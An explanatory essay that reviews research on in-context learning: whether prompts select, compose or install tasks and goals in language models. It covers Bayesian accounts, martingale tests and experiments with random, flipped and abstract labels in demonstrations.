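# Do prompts install new goals in a language model or only select existing ones?

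## What would it mean for a prompt to install a goal?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is. The result depends on the network's weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token across a vast body of text, and gradient descent shifts the weights a little each time to reduce the error. The second stage, post-training, turns this text predictor into an assistant and suppresses behaviour that its developers do not want. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) describes two common methods: further training on examples of instructions and how to follow them, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of the model's answers as a reward.

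A model's weights normally stay fixed after training. People then steer the model through the prompt, the text it receives before it writes anything. A prompt may contain a question, standing instructions from the company that runs the service, documents, or the conversation so far. It must fit in the context window, which holds a limited number of tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that anything that should carry over from one call of the model to the next has to be put in the window again.

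Prompts can also teach by example, or at least appear to. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, a model with a context window of 2,048 tokens. The researchers filled the window with demonstrations, typically 10 to 100, and ended with an input that had no answer. Each demonstration was an input with its answer, such as an English sentence and its French translation. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one demonstration and 71.2% with several, all with the same weights. Brown and colleagues called this in-context learning, meaning a change in a model's behaviour that comes from the contents of its prompt.

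The term "in-context learning" has since widened. In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) apply it to any case where a model has learned in training to use earlier material in a sequence to better predict later material. This covers instructions, such as a request to translate into French, and role descriptions as well as demonstrations. Earlier researchers had used a role description to improve GPT-3's translations, introducing the answer as the work of a "masterful French translator". The wide sense matters here because people rarely give a model a goal by listing examples. They usually state the goal or describe a character who would have it.

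It was unclear from the start whether any of this is learning. Brown and colleagues wrote that a model uses abilities from pretraining "to rapidly adapt to or recognize the desired task", and added in a footnote that their terms were meant to stay neutral between the two. They pictured a spectrum from tasks GPT-3 had seen in training, perhaps in another format, to skills it learns from scratch. Translation must lie near the first end, and they thought unscrambling words or using invented ones was likely to lie at the second. Researchers still describe the process differently. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the prompt as information that the model recognises, "selecting the desired model context", while Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, write of models that learn patterns absent from their training.

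### Tasks and goals

Nearly all the experiments on this question concern tasks. A task is a mapping from inputs to outputs, such as from a film review to the label "positive" or "negative". *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2024) defines a task as a pair of probability distributions, one over the inputs and one over the responses to each input. Neither distribution refers to a state of the world that the responses should bring about.

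A goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour keeps tending towards across different circumstances, including ones the prompt did not describe. Suppose a prompt contains twenty lists of air fares, each followed by its lowest fare. A model that gives the lowest fare on the twenty-first list has performed a task. Now suppose the same model is using a booking site and has been told to get a traveller to Lisbon as cheaply as possible. The cheapest airline charges for luggage, the payment page fails, and a coach company has a sale. If the model keeps adjusting its actions to make the trip cheap, it has a goal in this sense, whereas picking the smallest number on the first page and stopping would only be performing a task.

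Psychologists test people for something similar by measuring persistence. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes one test in which people try to make words from sets of letters, some of which can't form a word, and researchers measure how long they keep trying. The paper also separates goal-directedness from capability. A model may fail to achieve an outcome because it lacks the skill or because it has the skill but doesn't use it, and only the second counts against its having the goal.

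A result about tasks therefore does not automatically apply to goals. Brown and colleagues suggested that a useful assistant has to act towards goals, and that prediction alone may be the wrong way to think about its work. Lampinen and colleagues see more continuity between tasks and goals. They point to a long line of work on agents that receive goals in plain language and can follow some instructions not seen in training. That work is a reason to expect the same questions to arise for goals, but only a weak reason to expect the same answers, since those agents were trained to pursue stated goals and a text predictor may not have been.

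### Selection, composition and acquisition

A prompt that changes what a model does might be doing any of three things.

A prompt might select a goal, which means raising the weight of a task, persona or goal that training had already made available. A persona is a character with stable traits and values that a model can simulate, such as the assistant. Suppose a prompt pairs France with Paris and Japan with Tokyo, then names Kenya. Pretraining text gives Kenya's capital many times, so the examples only help indicate which stored fact to produce. They leave some ambiguity, because Paris and Tokyo are also the largest cities in their countries. Adding Australia and Canberra would remove it, because Canberra is the capital but not the largest city.

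The model might compose, combining abilities it learned in training to do a task that the training data did not contain. Suppose the demonstrations are film reviews, with A after the favourable ones and B after the unfavourable ones. Perhaps no text in the training data sorts reviews this way, but the model can judge the sentiment of a review and then swap that judgment for the matching letter. Li and colleagues define composition in this way, with the output of one task serving as the input of the next. *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction* (2023) argues that the ability comes from language itself, because in-context learning recombines operations already at work in ordinary text.

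Or the prompt might give the model a mapping or goal that is neither stored in the model nor built from stored parts. For example, suppose a coin toss for each of the 21 consonants decides whether made-up words starting with that consonant are labeled "zup" or "nim". There are 2²¹ such rules, about two million, and no text contains the one the coin produced, so a model that labels new words correctly must have learned the rule from the demonstrations in the prompt.

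A sceptic can reply that the model learned in training what a first letter is and to treat like cases alike. This is right, and the same is true of any rule a person could write down. If the parts are small enough, anything a model acquires can be described as a combination of parts it already had. The distinction between acquiring and combining is therefore meaningful only when a researcher specifies the parts in advance.

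Goals can also be selected, composed or acquired. An instruction to act as a cautious accountant may select a persona that is common in the training text. An instruction to keep an invented quantity high in an invented game may compose a new aim out of familiar ones. A model would acquire a goal if it developed a lasting tendency to pursue an outcome that was neither in its training nor composed from familiar aims. Strictly speaking, only this would count as installing a goal, but composition could matter as much in practice. If prompts only select goals, a developer could in principle list the goals a model might pursue by studying its training. If prompts can also compose goals, that list would be far too long for anyone to read, and if they can make a model acquire goals, studying its training could not produce a complete list.

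The three possibilities lead to different expectations in an experiment:

| | Speed of learning | Typical failures | New inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | A few demonstrations are enough, and errors in them do little harm | Answers drift back to a familiar task when the demonstrations depart from it | As good as the stored task, even far from anything in the prompt |
| Composition | Slower at first, then quick once the right combination is in place | Accuracy falls as the number of parts grows, or when one part is weak | Good wherever every part works |
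| Acquisition | Set by how much information the rule contains, however unfamiliar it is | Too few demonstrations, or demonstrations that fit several rules | Only as good as the demonstrations allow |

The consonant rule illustrates the last row. Conveying the whole rule takes at least 21 demonstrations, and any learner has to guess when a word starts with a letter that hasn't appeared yet. By contrast, three country-capital pairs are enough for a model to give nearly two hundred capitals.

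Li and colleagues tested predictions of this kind on LLaMA2, a family of openly available models. They replaced the answers in standard classification tasks with unrelated words. If prompts only select existing abilities, the model should have had to guess, because the altered task was almost certainly not in its training data. The largest model started near chance, but its score rose above 80% as it received more demonstrations. The researchers then disguised the inputs instead of the answers. A general-purpose learner should find that version about as easy, but the model stayed at chance however many demonstrations it received. These results fit composition best, although they come from one family of models that is now old, and disguised inputs are also harder to read, which could explain the model's failure on them.

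### The objection from fixed weights

A critic could call the question empty. Once a model's weights are fixed, they determine the probability of every response to every possible prompt, so a prompt can only select something already there. Sewon Min, who led a well-known experiment on random labels, takes a related position in The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context*. She argues that if learning means gaining an intrinsic ability the model did not have, then "learning has to be with gradient updates", and whatever happens later is a consequence of pretraining.

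The premise is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it alone. A pocket calculator's circuits also determine its answer to every sum, but that doesn't mean it contains a list of sums. Neural network researchers recognized this long before language models. According to *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025), Cotter, Conwell and Younger argued for "fixed-weight learning" in the 1990s, and in 2001 Hochreiter and colleagues trained a network that could then fit new regression problems from the examples in its input. The network's internal activity changed from one problem to the next, but its weights stayed the same.

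Even the phrase "fixed weights" is partly a matter of description. Dherin and colleagues studied the transformer, the design behind most language models, in which a layer known as attention mixes information across tokens and passes the result to an ordinary network layer with weights W. Write A(x) for the attention output at token x without some context C, and A(C, x) for the output with it. Now delete the context and change the weights by

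ΔW = W (A(C, x) − A(x)) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖².

Multiplying (W + ΔW) by A(x) gives exactly W A(C, x), which is what the layer computes when the context is present. A prompt thus has the same effect as a small edit to the weights. Dherin and colleagues stress that the weights never actually change. The equivalent edit also differs from token to token. The identity holds for any text, even in an untrained network, so it does not show that the model has learned anything. But it does show that a change of weights and a change of prompt need not be different in kind.

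Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) give the clearest counterexample to the critic's inference in *Ask, and it shall be given*. They proved that a single transformer of finite size can compute every computable function, given a suitable prompt for each. The prompt contains a program for a simple machine with two tapes, whose instructions are to move along a tape, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another line, or halt. The transformer runs the program and writes a record of each step. There are infinitely many computable functions and only finitely many weights, so the weights cannot store each function separately. Qiu and colleagues built this transformer by hand, with exact arithmetic, and the proof does not imply that training produces anything like it. It is also a case of composition by the definitions above, since every program combines the same few instructions. The proof still shows that a model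 with fixed weights can have an unlimited repertoire.

Other fixed networks have narrower repertoires, so the three possibilities have different implications for them. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, proved that for some sets of questions no fixed transformer can reach every possible set of answers to a given accuracy with written prompts of manageable length. Part of the reason is that there are far more possible answers than short prompts. With ten symbols there are a million answers six symbols long but only 1,110 prompts of one to three symbols, and each prompt can make only one answer the most likely. Very long prompts drown out the question, so the transformer gives the same answer to many different questions. Yu and colleagues see no conflict between their theorems and Qiu's result, which depends on a specially constructed transformer.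 Their theorems cover arbitrary answers, so they do not identify which useful tasks a particular trained model cannot be prompted to do.

Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, used a much simpler setting to identify exactly where prompting falls short of changing the weights. They trained networks to predict coin flips, with a new coin of random bias for each sequence. They then froze the weights and looked for a prefix that would turn the network into an ideal predictor for a chosen source. Such a prefix exists for a single coin that lands heads a fifth of the time. They found none for a source that first picks at random between that coin and one that lands heads four-fifths of the time, although training had covered both coins. A run with one-fifth heads is evidence for the first coin, and a balanced run is evidence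 for a fair coin, but no run can narrow the possibilities to exactly the two coins in the source. The critic is right that the weights fix the response to each prompt, but retraining the weights could produce this predictor when no prompt could.

Besides reach, selecting a goal and installing one can differ in how the model handles a new input. Two models can agree on every demonstration but differ on the next input, because one has settled on a familiar task and the other has followed the evidence in the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues want researchers to test whether a model can take in something new, whether it can do so from an instruction as well as from examples, and how flexibly it can use the result, for instance whether it can apply a function to fractions after seeing it used only on whole numbers. They count it as learning when a model reads a truly novel definition and then uses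 it to answer questions. Min could accept all such results and still not call this learning. Their remaining disagreement would then be about vocabulary, and the predictions in the table do not depend on it.

It is harder to know when a task is novel. Genewein and colleagues identify a second limit on prompts, for tasks outside the support of training, meaning the set of tasks to which training gave more than zero probability. They add that this limit applies only to substantially new tasks. A coin whose exact bias never came up in training would not qualify, because the network handles the whole range of biases. They concede that it is hard to say what would qualify for the largest language models, since nobody has an explicit description of what the training text covered. Experimenters can get around this by training a small model on data they control completely, or by giving a large model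 a task so arbitrary that its training text is unlikely to have contained it.

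## How could a prompt select something the model already has?

A short biography usually gives a person's name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model predicts such text better if it can tell early that the document is a biography, because "German" then becomes a likely word after "Albert Einstein was". Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) argued in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that in-context learning is a by-product of this ability to infer the kind of document. A prompt that lists Einstein as German and Gandhi as Indian, then breaks off after "Marie Curie was", doesn't look like a normal biography, but it repeats the step from name to nationality, and GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. On this view, the examples only indicate which kind of text to continue, without teaching the model anything about nationalities.

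Xie and colleagues call the hidden property that shapes a whole document a concept. In a prompt made of demonstrations, the concept is the task. If a model has fitted its training text perfectly, its prediction is an average over tasks:

p(output | prompt) = Σₜ p(output | prompt, t) · p(t | prompt).

Here t stands for a task, and p(t | prompt) is the weight that the task has once the model has read the prompt. Bayes' rule, the standard recipe for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, makes this weight proportional to

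p(t) · p(prompt | t).

The first factor is the prior, which in the ideal case is how common task t was in training. The second is the likelihood, or how probable the prompt would be if t were the task. Nobody programs this calculation into the model or gives it a list of tasks, but a perfect predictor of text from many sources has to produce the same numbers, however it works inside.

### A worked example

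Suppose a model has only two ways to treat a film review. It can label the review as positive or negative, which has a prior of 0.01, or it can carry on as an ordinary film website would, which has a prior of 0.99. Suppose also that each demonstration, a review followed by its correct label, is three times likelier under the labelling task. The true ratio would probably be larger, but three keeps the arithmetic easy. After n demonstrations the odds in favour of labelling are

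(0.01 / 0.99) × 3ⁿ.

After four demonstrations the odds are 81 to 99, so labelling has a weight of 81/180, or 0.45. One more demonstration makes it the favourite:

| Demonstrations | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the labelling task | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.998 |

Each demonstration adds the same amount, log 3, to the log odds, so even a low prior takes few demonstrations to overcome. If the prior were one in a million instead of one in a hundred, labelling would take the lead at the thirteenth demonstration instead of the fifth. This matters when training makes a behaviour rare without removing it. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) found that small amounts of post-training had this effect on toy models.

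But if a task has a prior of zero, no number of examples can raise its weight, because zero times 3ⁿ is still zero. The weights must still add up to one, so they concentrate on whichever available task makes the demonstrations most probable. As examples accumulated, a model in this position would grow more confident in the wrong task rather than more hesitant.

In practice it is hard to tell a zero prior from a tiny one. With a prior of 10⁻⁵⁰⁰, the labelling task would need more than a thousand demonstrations to become the most probable task, and a small context window could not fit that many. When a model fails to pick up a task from fifty examples, the task may have a prior of zero or merely a very small one.

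### What the account predicts

The table shows the first prediction, that learning should look sudden. The first two demonstrations raise the weight of the labelling task by only 0.07, while the three that raise it from 0.21 to 0.88 greatly change the model's answers. Evidence accumulates steadily throughout the prompt, and the change becomes visible when two tasks have nearly equal weight.

Some errors in the demonstrations should also do little damage, because the likelihood covers the whole demonstration, including the review, the layout and the choice of labels. Suppose the factor of three combines a factor of 2 for a review followed by either "positive" or "negative" with a factor of 1.5 for the correct label. A demonstration with the wrong label then contributes a factor of 2/1.5, or about 1.33, which still slightly favours the labelling task. If five labels out of ten are wrong, the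 label factors cancel and the odds are 2¹⁰ to 99, which gives the task a weight of 0.91. But if training also made a reversed labelling task available, consistently wrong labels would be evidence for that task.

The demonstrations must also outweigh the noise that the prompt's format introduces. A biography rarely jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so each join between examples is improbable under the very task that the examples illustrate. Xie and colleagues proved that the model's most likely answer still becomes the best possible one as the number of examples grows, provided that for every rival task θ

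Σⱼ KLⱼ(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim.

The left side adds up, token by token, how far the true task θ*'s predictions differ from the rival's, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The right side bounds the misleading evidence from the start of each example and from the separators between examples. Longer examples add terms on the left without adding any on the right, so they make the task easier to identify. The proof assumes that θ* is in the support and that the text comes from a particular kind of random process. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) cautions that the result is not a theorem about arbitrary prompts in natural language.

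That process is a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between unseen states and emits a token from each. Xie and colleagues built a small artificial language from five of these models, each with its own probabilities of moving between states. They generated 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens, and used them to train transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. The prompts held up to 64 examples, each 3 to 10 tokens long. Both networks became more accurate with more examples and with longer ones, as the theory predicts.

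The failures in this experiment are more informative than the successes, because the researchers knew exactly what the support was. A transformer trained on one concept gained nothing from examples, since it had nothing to choose between. A transformer trained on random text containing every possible pair of neighbouring tokens didn't benefit either. When prompts came from five new concepts, the transformer trained on the original five failed at all of them, which is the hard limit the formula implies. However, training on only five concepts does little to make a network develop anything more flexible than a way of telling those five apart, so the same limit may not apply to a model trained on much more varied text.

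Sudden switches also occur in a full-scale language model. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 demonstrations of an assistant answering yes or no to statements about itself in the manner of some persona, such as a narcissist. The probability of a new answer in character stayed low, rose steeply and then levelled off. They described the curve with

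log odds = b + γN¹⁻ᵅ,

where N is the number of demonstrations, b reflects the prior, and γ and α describe how fast evidence builds up. If α is zero, this is the straight line of the worked example. They allowed for a higher α because models gain less from each further demonstration. With α at one half, for instance, it would take four times as many demonstrations to double the evidence.

Bigelow and colleagues could also shift the curve by adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activity. In their formula, this acts like a change of prior, so the tipping point comes after fewer or more demonstrations. The predicted and observed numbers of demonstrations at that point had a correlation of 0.97. This strongly supports the idea of a prior plus accumulating evidence, but the formula allows only two options, the persona and everything else, and describes averages over many prompts. It also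 discounts later examples, which an ideal Bayesian would have no reason to do if the examples were independent.

### Are language models Bayesian?

A curve of the right shape could come from something other than Bayesian inference, so other researchers have checked rules that a Bayesian learner must follow. Suppose a prompt lists 50 flips of a coin and the model gives heads a probability of 0.7 on the next one. The model then generates 25 more flips and makes a new prediction. These flips add no information about the coin, so the prediction may rise or fall in a single run but should still average 0.7 over many runs. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

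The martingale property follows if a learner treats the flips as exchangeable, meaning it gives a sequence the same probability in any order. A theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti connects this to Bayesian inference. Under mild conditions, predictions for an infinite exchangeable sequence can always be written as an average over some hidden quantity, such as the coin's bias, weighted by prior and likelihood. A model that breaks the martingale property therefore cannot be a Bayesian learner of this kind.

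Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) applied the test to models from Llama 2 to GPT-4 in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* Given 50 coin flips, most models passed when they generated 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception. Failures were more frequent when they generated 100. Nearly all the models clearly failed on numbers drawn from a bell curve, even in short continuations. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on statements about patients' symptoms and illnesses. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. They warned that if a company used such a model to fill in the missing half of a clinical trial, the forecast for a patient could depend on whether the model filled in that patient first or last.

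This result rules out exact Bayesian inference on exchangeable data. It is weaker evidence against Xie's account, in which the examples are not exchangeable. In a hidden Markov model, the state at the end of one example affects the start of the next, so even a perfect predictor may give different answers when the order changes. Xie and colleagues had reported that reordering the same four examples changed their small transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Falck and colleagues also acknowledge that their small artificial datasets don't reflect how people commonly use language models.

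In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the test to more ordinary material by having Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice commonsense question many times in a row, with its earlier answers still in the context. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. A steady average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it. The coin experiments showed the reverse pattern, with short continuations passing and long ones failing, so the departures from Bayes may depend heavily on the task.

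Another reply is that the errors are small. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that order effects rule out exact inference and examine how much worse they make the predictions. They showed models from the Qwen2.5 family a random series of zeros and ones. After 256 symbols, the 14-billion-parameter model's loss on the next prediction was 0.011 bits higher than an ideal Bayesian predictor's, and the 7-billion-parameter model's was 0.020 bits higher. For comparison, the outcome of a fair coin flip carries one bit. The predictions were also closer to the Bayesian ideal than to the symbols' frequencies so far, especially after only a few symbols. Unlike a Bayesian predictor, a frequency count gives no chance to a symbol that hasn't appeared yet.

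Researchers agree less about what causes the remaining errors. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) attributes most of them to the prior, finding that models start with a skewed expectation about the coin and then update it broadly as they should. In *BayesBench* (2026), a similar test with up to 100 flips, models usually moved their estimates in the right direction but by the wrong amount. After 6 heads in 8 flips, a learner who initially treats every possible bias as equally likely should give the next flip a 7/10 chance of heads. Small models' estimates often stayed too close to one half, and larger models' estimates often went too far towards zero or one. This overconfidence is hard to explain by the prior alone, because a prior should matter less as flips accumulate.

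Models can do much better when they reason in writing. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented worlds with eight classes of protein and gave models the prior, the results of up to six experiments and every probability needed to interpret them. Models that had to answer at once gave poor probabilities, although the newer ones often picked the most likely class. With reasoning switched on, three recent models came close to the exact answer by writing out Bayes' rule and working through it. So a model can do the calculation when a prompt sets it as a problem, but the experiment didn't test what happens when a model simply continues a list of examples, as in Xie's account.

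The results favour a modest version of the account. The prior and the evidence in the prompt predict the broad course of in-context learning well, and sometimes very precisely. But the models' individual updates depend on the order of the evidence and are often too weak or too strong.

### Bayesian behaviour without a stored list

A predictor can follow Bayes' rule perfectly without having a list of tasks to select from. Suppose a network is trained to predict draws from two urns, one with 20% red balls and the other with 80%. The prompt then shows 100 draws from a new urn, 60 of them red. A predictor that stores the two urns compares how well each explains the draws. The 80% urn explains them better by a factor of 4²⁰, about a trillion, so the predictor puts the chance of another red ball at 80%. A predictor that treats every proportion of red as equally likely beforehand puts the chance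 at 61/102, or about 60%, which matches the draws. Both follow Bayes' rule and differ only in their priors, since the first predictor's prior covers two urns and the second's covers every possible urn.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues trained transformers on urns like these and on two other kinds of problem to find out which predictor a network comes to resemble (*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, 2025). Networks trained on few urns behaved as if they had stored them, while those trained on many behaved like the general predictor, which also works for new urns. For numbers in between, a network often behaved like the general predictor at first, then gradually more as if it had stored the urns as training continued.

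They explain this as a rational trade-off. The stored list predicts the training data better, but it takes more information to describe, and neural networks tend to find simple solutions first. The log odds of the list over the general predictor are, in their model,

γN¹⁻ᵅ · ΔL − ΔKᵝ,

where N is now the number of training steps, ΔL is the list's advantage in predicting the training data, and ΔKᵝ is the penalty for its greater complexity. More training increases the first term, and more urns increase the penalty. With only three fitted numbers, α, β and γ, the formula matched the networks' predictions closely across all three problems. Earlier researchers had called the general predictor non-Bayesian because it is not the best one for the urns in training. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that it is the best one for the wider population those urns came from, so whether in-context learning counts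 as Bayesian depends on which assumptions one grants the learner.

A general predictor gives some prior probability to tasks outside its training data, and the number of examples needed to select an unusual task depends on how much probability that task receives. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2026) compares training mixtures in which extreme tasks are vanishingly rare with heavy-tailed mixtures in which they are merely uncommon. On a bell curve, a task ten units from the centre has a density about e⁻⁵⁰ times the peak, or 2 in 10²². On one common heavy-tailed curve, Student's t with three degrees of freedom, its density is about 1 in 1,200 of the peak, so far fewer examples can be enough to select it. However, the paper's theorems and experiments on numerical tasks indicate that a model trained on a heavy-tailed mixture generalises worse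 when training data are limited.

Xie and colleagues suggested how language models might handle more than a list of learned concepts. A concept might have separate parts for meaning and form, and a model that had learned general operations such as copying or reordering could apply them to meanings it had never seen them paired with. The prior would then cover combinations that no document contained, and the same formula would describe how the model combines the parts.

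Bayesian inference can even describe acquisition. Suppose a learner gives the same prior to every possible version of the consonant rule for "zup" and "nim". Each example with a new consonant eliminates half of the remaining versions, until only the right one is left. In Bayesian terms, the examples only shift weight among rules that had nonzero probability from the start, even though they supplied all the information that singled out the right one. Evidence that a model behaves like a Bayesian therefore can't settle whether its prompts select tasks or install them. That depends on whether training left the model with a stock of particular tasks or with a general way of forming new ones.

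## What happens when the labels in the examples are wrong or meaningless?

To test whether a prompt selects a task or teaches a new one, we can change the labels in its examples and see whether the model's answers change. Suppose a prompt contains sixteen film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by an unlabelled review: "A warm, funny film with a wonderful cast." A good model answers "positive". The examples may have taught it that praise goes with that word, or they may only have made clear that the task was to judge sentiment, which it could already do.

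Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call these abilities task learning and task recognition. A model that relies on recognition alone satisfies

p(y | x, pairs) = p(y | x, reviews, labels),

where x is the new review and y its label. On the left, the answer may depend on which label follows which review. On the right, it depends only on which reviews and which labels the prompt contains. Anyone could shuffle the labels among the sixteen reviews without changing such a model's answer.

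With correct labels, recognition and learning lead to the same answer, so an experimenter has to tamper with the labels to tell them apart:

| Labels in the prompt | Answer from recognition alone | Answer from the pairings alone |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | positive | positive |
| Random | positive | a guess, because the pairings contain no rule |
| Abstract (A for praise, B for criticism) | a guess between A and B | A |
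| Flipped | positive | negative |

### Random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues tested language models on prompts whose sixteen examples had randomly chosen labels. With two possible labels, about half would be wrong. They used 26 datasets, covering tasks such as sentiment analysis, hate speech detection and question answering, and six models with between 774 million and 175 billion parameters, the largest being GPT-3. They scored each model in two ways, by how probable it made each label given the input and by how probable it made the input given each label. In nearly every case, random labels lowered the score by no more than 5 percentage points. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple-choice questions.

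Those prompts did not contain the right pairing, so the models must have learned in training that praise goes with "positive". GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, kept 97% of the benefit of the examples on multiple-choice questions even when every answer in the prompt was wrong. Its classification scores fell more, by nearly 10 points, but were still higher than its scores without examples.

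Other parts of the examples mattered more than correct labels. When Min and colleagues replaced the inputs with random sentences from unrelated text, scores fell by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the usual labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label from the input. Lists of only inputs or only labels helped little or not at all. For the warm, funny film, then, the examples show the model what kind of text to expect, which answers are permitted and what layout to follow.

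Min and colleagues concluded that these models "do not learn new tasks at test time", if learning means picking up the pairing of inputs and labels. They suspected that instructions also work by helping a model recover an ability it already has. This conjecture matters for goals given as instructions, but the experiments didn't test it.

The conclusion is also stronger than the evidence. Correct labels in a familiar task only repeat what the model knows, so a model may ignore them even if it can learn from labels. Similarly, a student who gets every sum right despite misprints in the textbook's answers knows arithmetic, but this doesn't show whether the student could learn an unfamiliar subject from a textbook.

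Accuracy can also hide the effect of the labels. Suppose a model reads a positive review and gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 when the labels in the prompt are correct and 0.57 when they are random. Both answers count as right, but the model is much less confident in the second. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) therefore measured probabilities in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*. On a standard collection of film reviews, random labels lowered the average log probability that Llama-2-70B gave to the right label by 0.51. In natural logarithms, that corresponds to multiplying the probability by 0.6, as in the example above.

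Kossen and colleagues found that Llama-2-70B did worse with random labels on all nine of their datasets. The effect grew as the prompts got longer, and in some Llama models accuracy fell towards chance. They point out that Min's team mostly used sixteen examples and tested only one model with more than 20 billion parameters, and that larger models react more strongly to random labels. Some of the scores in the earlier experiment were also already close to guessing, so random labels could not lower them much.

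Pan and colleagues found the same dependence on size. They tested three families of models, GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT, on 16 classification datasets. Accuracy rose with correct labels but stayed roughly flat with random ones as models grew from 350 million to 175 billion parameters and as prompts grew to 32 examples. Recognition seems to be easy for models of every size, which fits the predictions for selection. Even the smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 points above chance with eight randomly labelled examples.

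Prompts can help even when they contain no answers. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024) gave a model long lists of mathematics and science problems without solutions, and in some cases this worked about as well as including the solutions. They suggested that if a model already has the knowledge a task requires, anything that narrows down which knowledge to use can help. A model can't learn a method of solution from an unanswered problem, so the benefit has to come from something like recognition. Min's lists of unlabelled inputs did not help, possibly because a short classification prompt without labels leaves the permitted answers unclear.

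A newer experiment shows how much depends on those permitted answers. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six open models, including two from the Qwen3.5 family, eight examples that all had the same label. If eight film reviews are all labelled "negative", the models call a favourable one "negative" too. In the main test, eight descriptions of animals were all labelled "cat" and the new description was of a dog. The models got between 0% and 12% of the answers right, compared with 51% to 86% when the prompt used both labels equally. Qwen3-8B got 42% right when seven of the eight labels were "cat" but nothing right when all eight were.

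Liu argues that models treat the labels in a prompt as a complete list of possible answers. Random labels would then do little harm because both "positive" and "negative" remain on the list. If all eight examples have the same label, repeating it is not unreasonable, since the examples are good evidence that the task is to give that label every time. But this behaviour shows that a model can represent the right answer and still not give it. In one of the Llama models, Liu could read the right answer from activity in the middle layers before later layers overrode it.

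### Meaningless labels

An experimenter can force a model to use the pairings by writing A after every favourable review and B after every unfavourable one. Neither letter suggests a favourable or unfavourable review, so the model can do better than guessing only if it has worked out from the sixteen examples what the letters stand for.

To keep other clues out, Pan and colleagues removed all instructions and drew a new assignment of symbols to classes for every prompt, since even the digit 0 turned out to be associated with "negative". Accuracy now rose with model size and the number of examples. Small models gained little from extra examples and mostly did worse than they had with random but meaningful labels. With sixteen examples, the largest GPT-3 model and OPT-66B did as well as they had with the correct ordinary labels. LLaMA-65B also improved but didn't come quite as close to its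 accuracy with those labels.

Models also learned letters and numbers as labels more easily than signs such as @ and #, perhaps because letters and numbers are more common in training text. They learned new names for sentiments faster than new names for logical relations between sentences, which are harder to judge.

In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Lu, Chen and colleagues at Google replaced the labels in seven tasks with "foo" and "bar". Large models lost little accuracy, while small ones lost much more. In a task that required judging whether one sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters scored no better than guessing, while the 540-billion-parameter version did clearly better. Swapping the two nonsense words or using the names of fruit usually made little difference. Kossen and colleagues likewise found that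 models learned "A for positive" and "B for positive" about equally fast, as expected if the models have no prior preference for either pairing.

This is evidence of task learning, but the amount of learning may be small. Once a model has recognised that the reviews differ in sentiment, there are only two ways to assign the labels, so it has just one bit of information left to learn. It may need more than one example to rule out other differences between the two groups, such as length or genre, but it doesn't have to learn what praise is. Pan's team acknowledged that models might connect the pattern in the prompt to concepts from pretraining, and that this could to some extent count as an advanced form of task recognition. On this view, a model given abstract labels only has to retrieve a familiar concept and give it a new name, which would be combining existing abilities rather than acquiring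 a new one.

An experiment by Lu and colleagues supports this reading. They kept the labels "foo" and "bar" but replaced words in the inputs with other words from the same prompt. When they replaced every word, even the largest models did no better than chance on almost every task. It seems that a model can learn a new label for praise only if it can still recognise the praise. Li and colleagues had found a similar failure when they disguised the inputs of classification tasks. However, a learner would have to unscramble most of the words to solve the altered task, and Lu's team acknowledges that a person would struggle with it too. The failure therefore shows that the models depended on meaning, but it doesn't show that they lack any general ability to learn.

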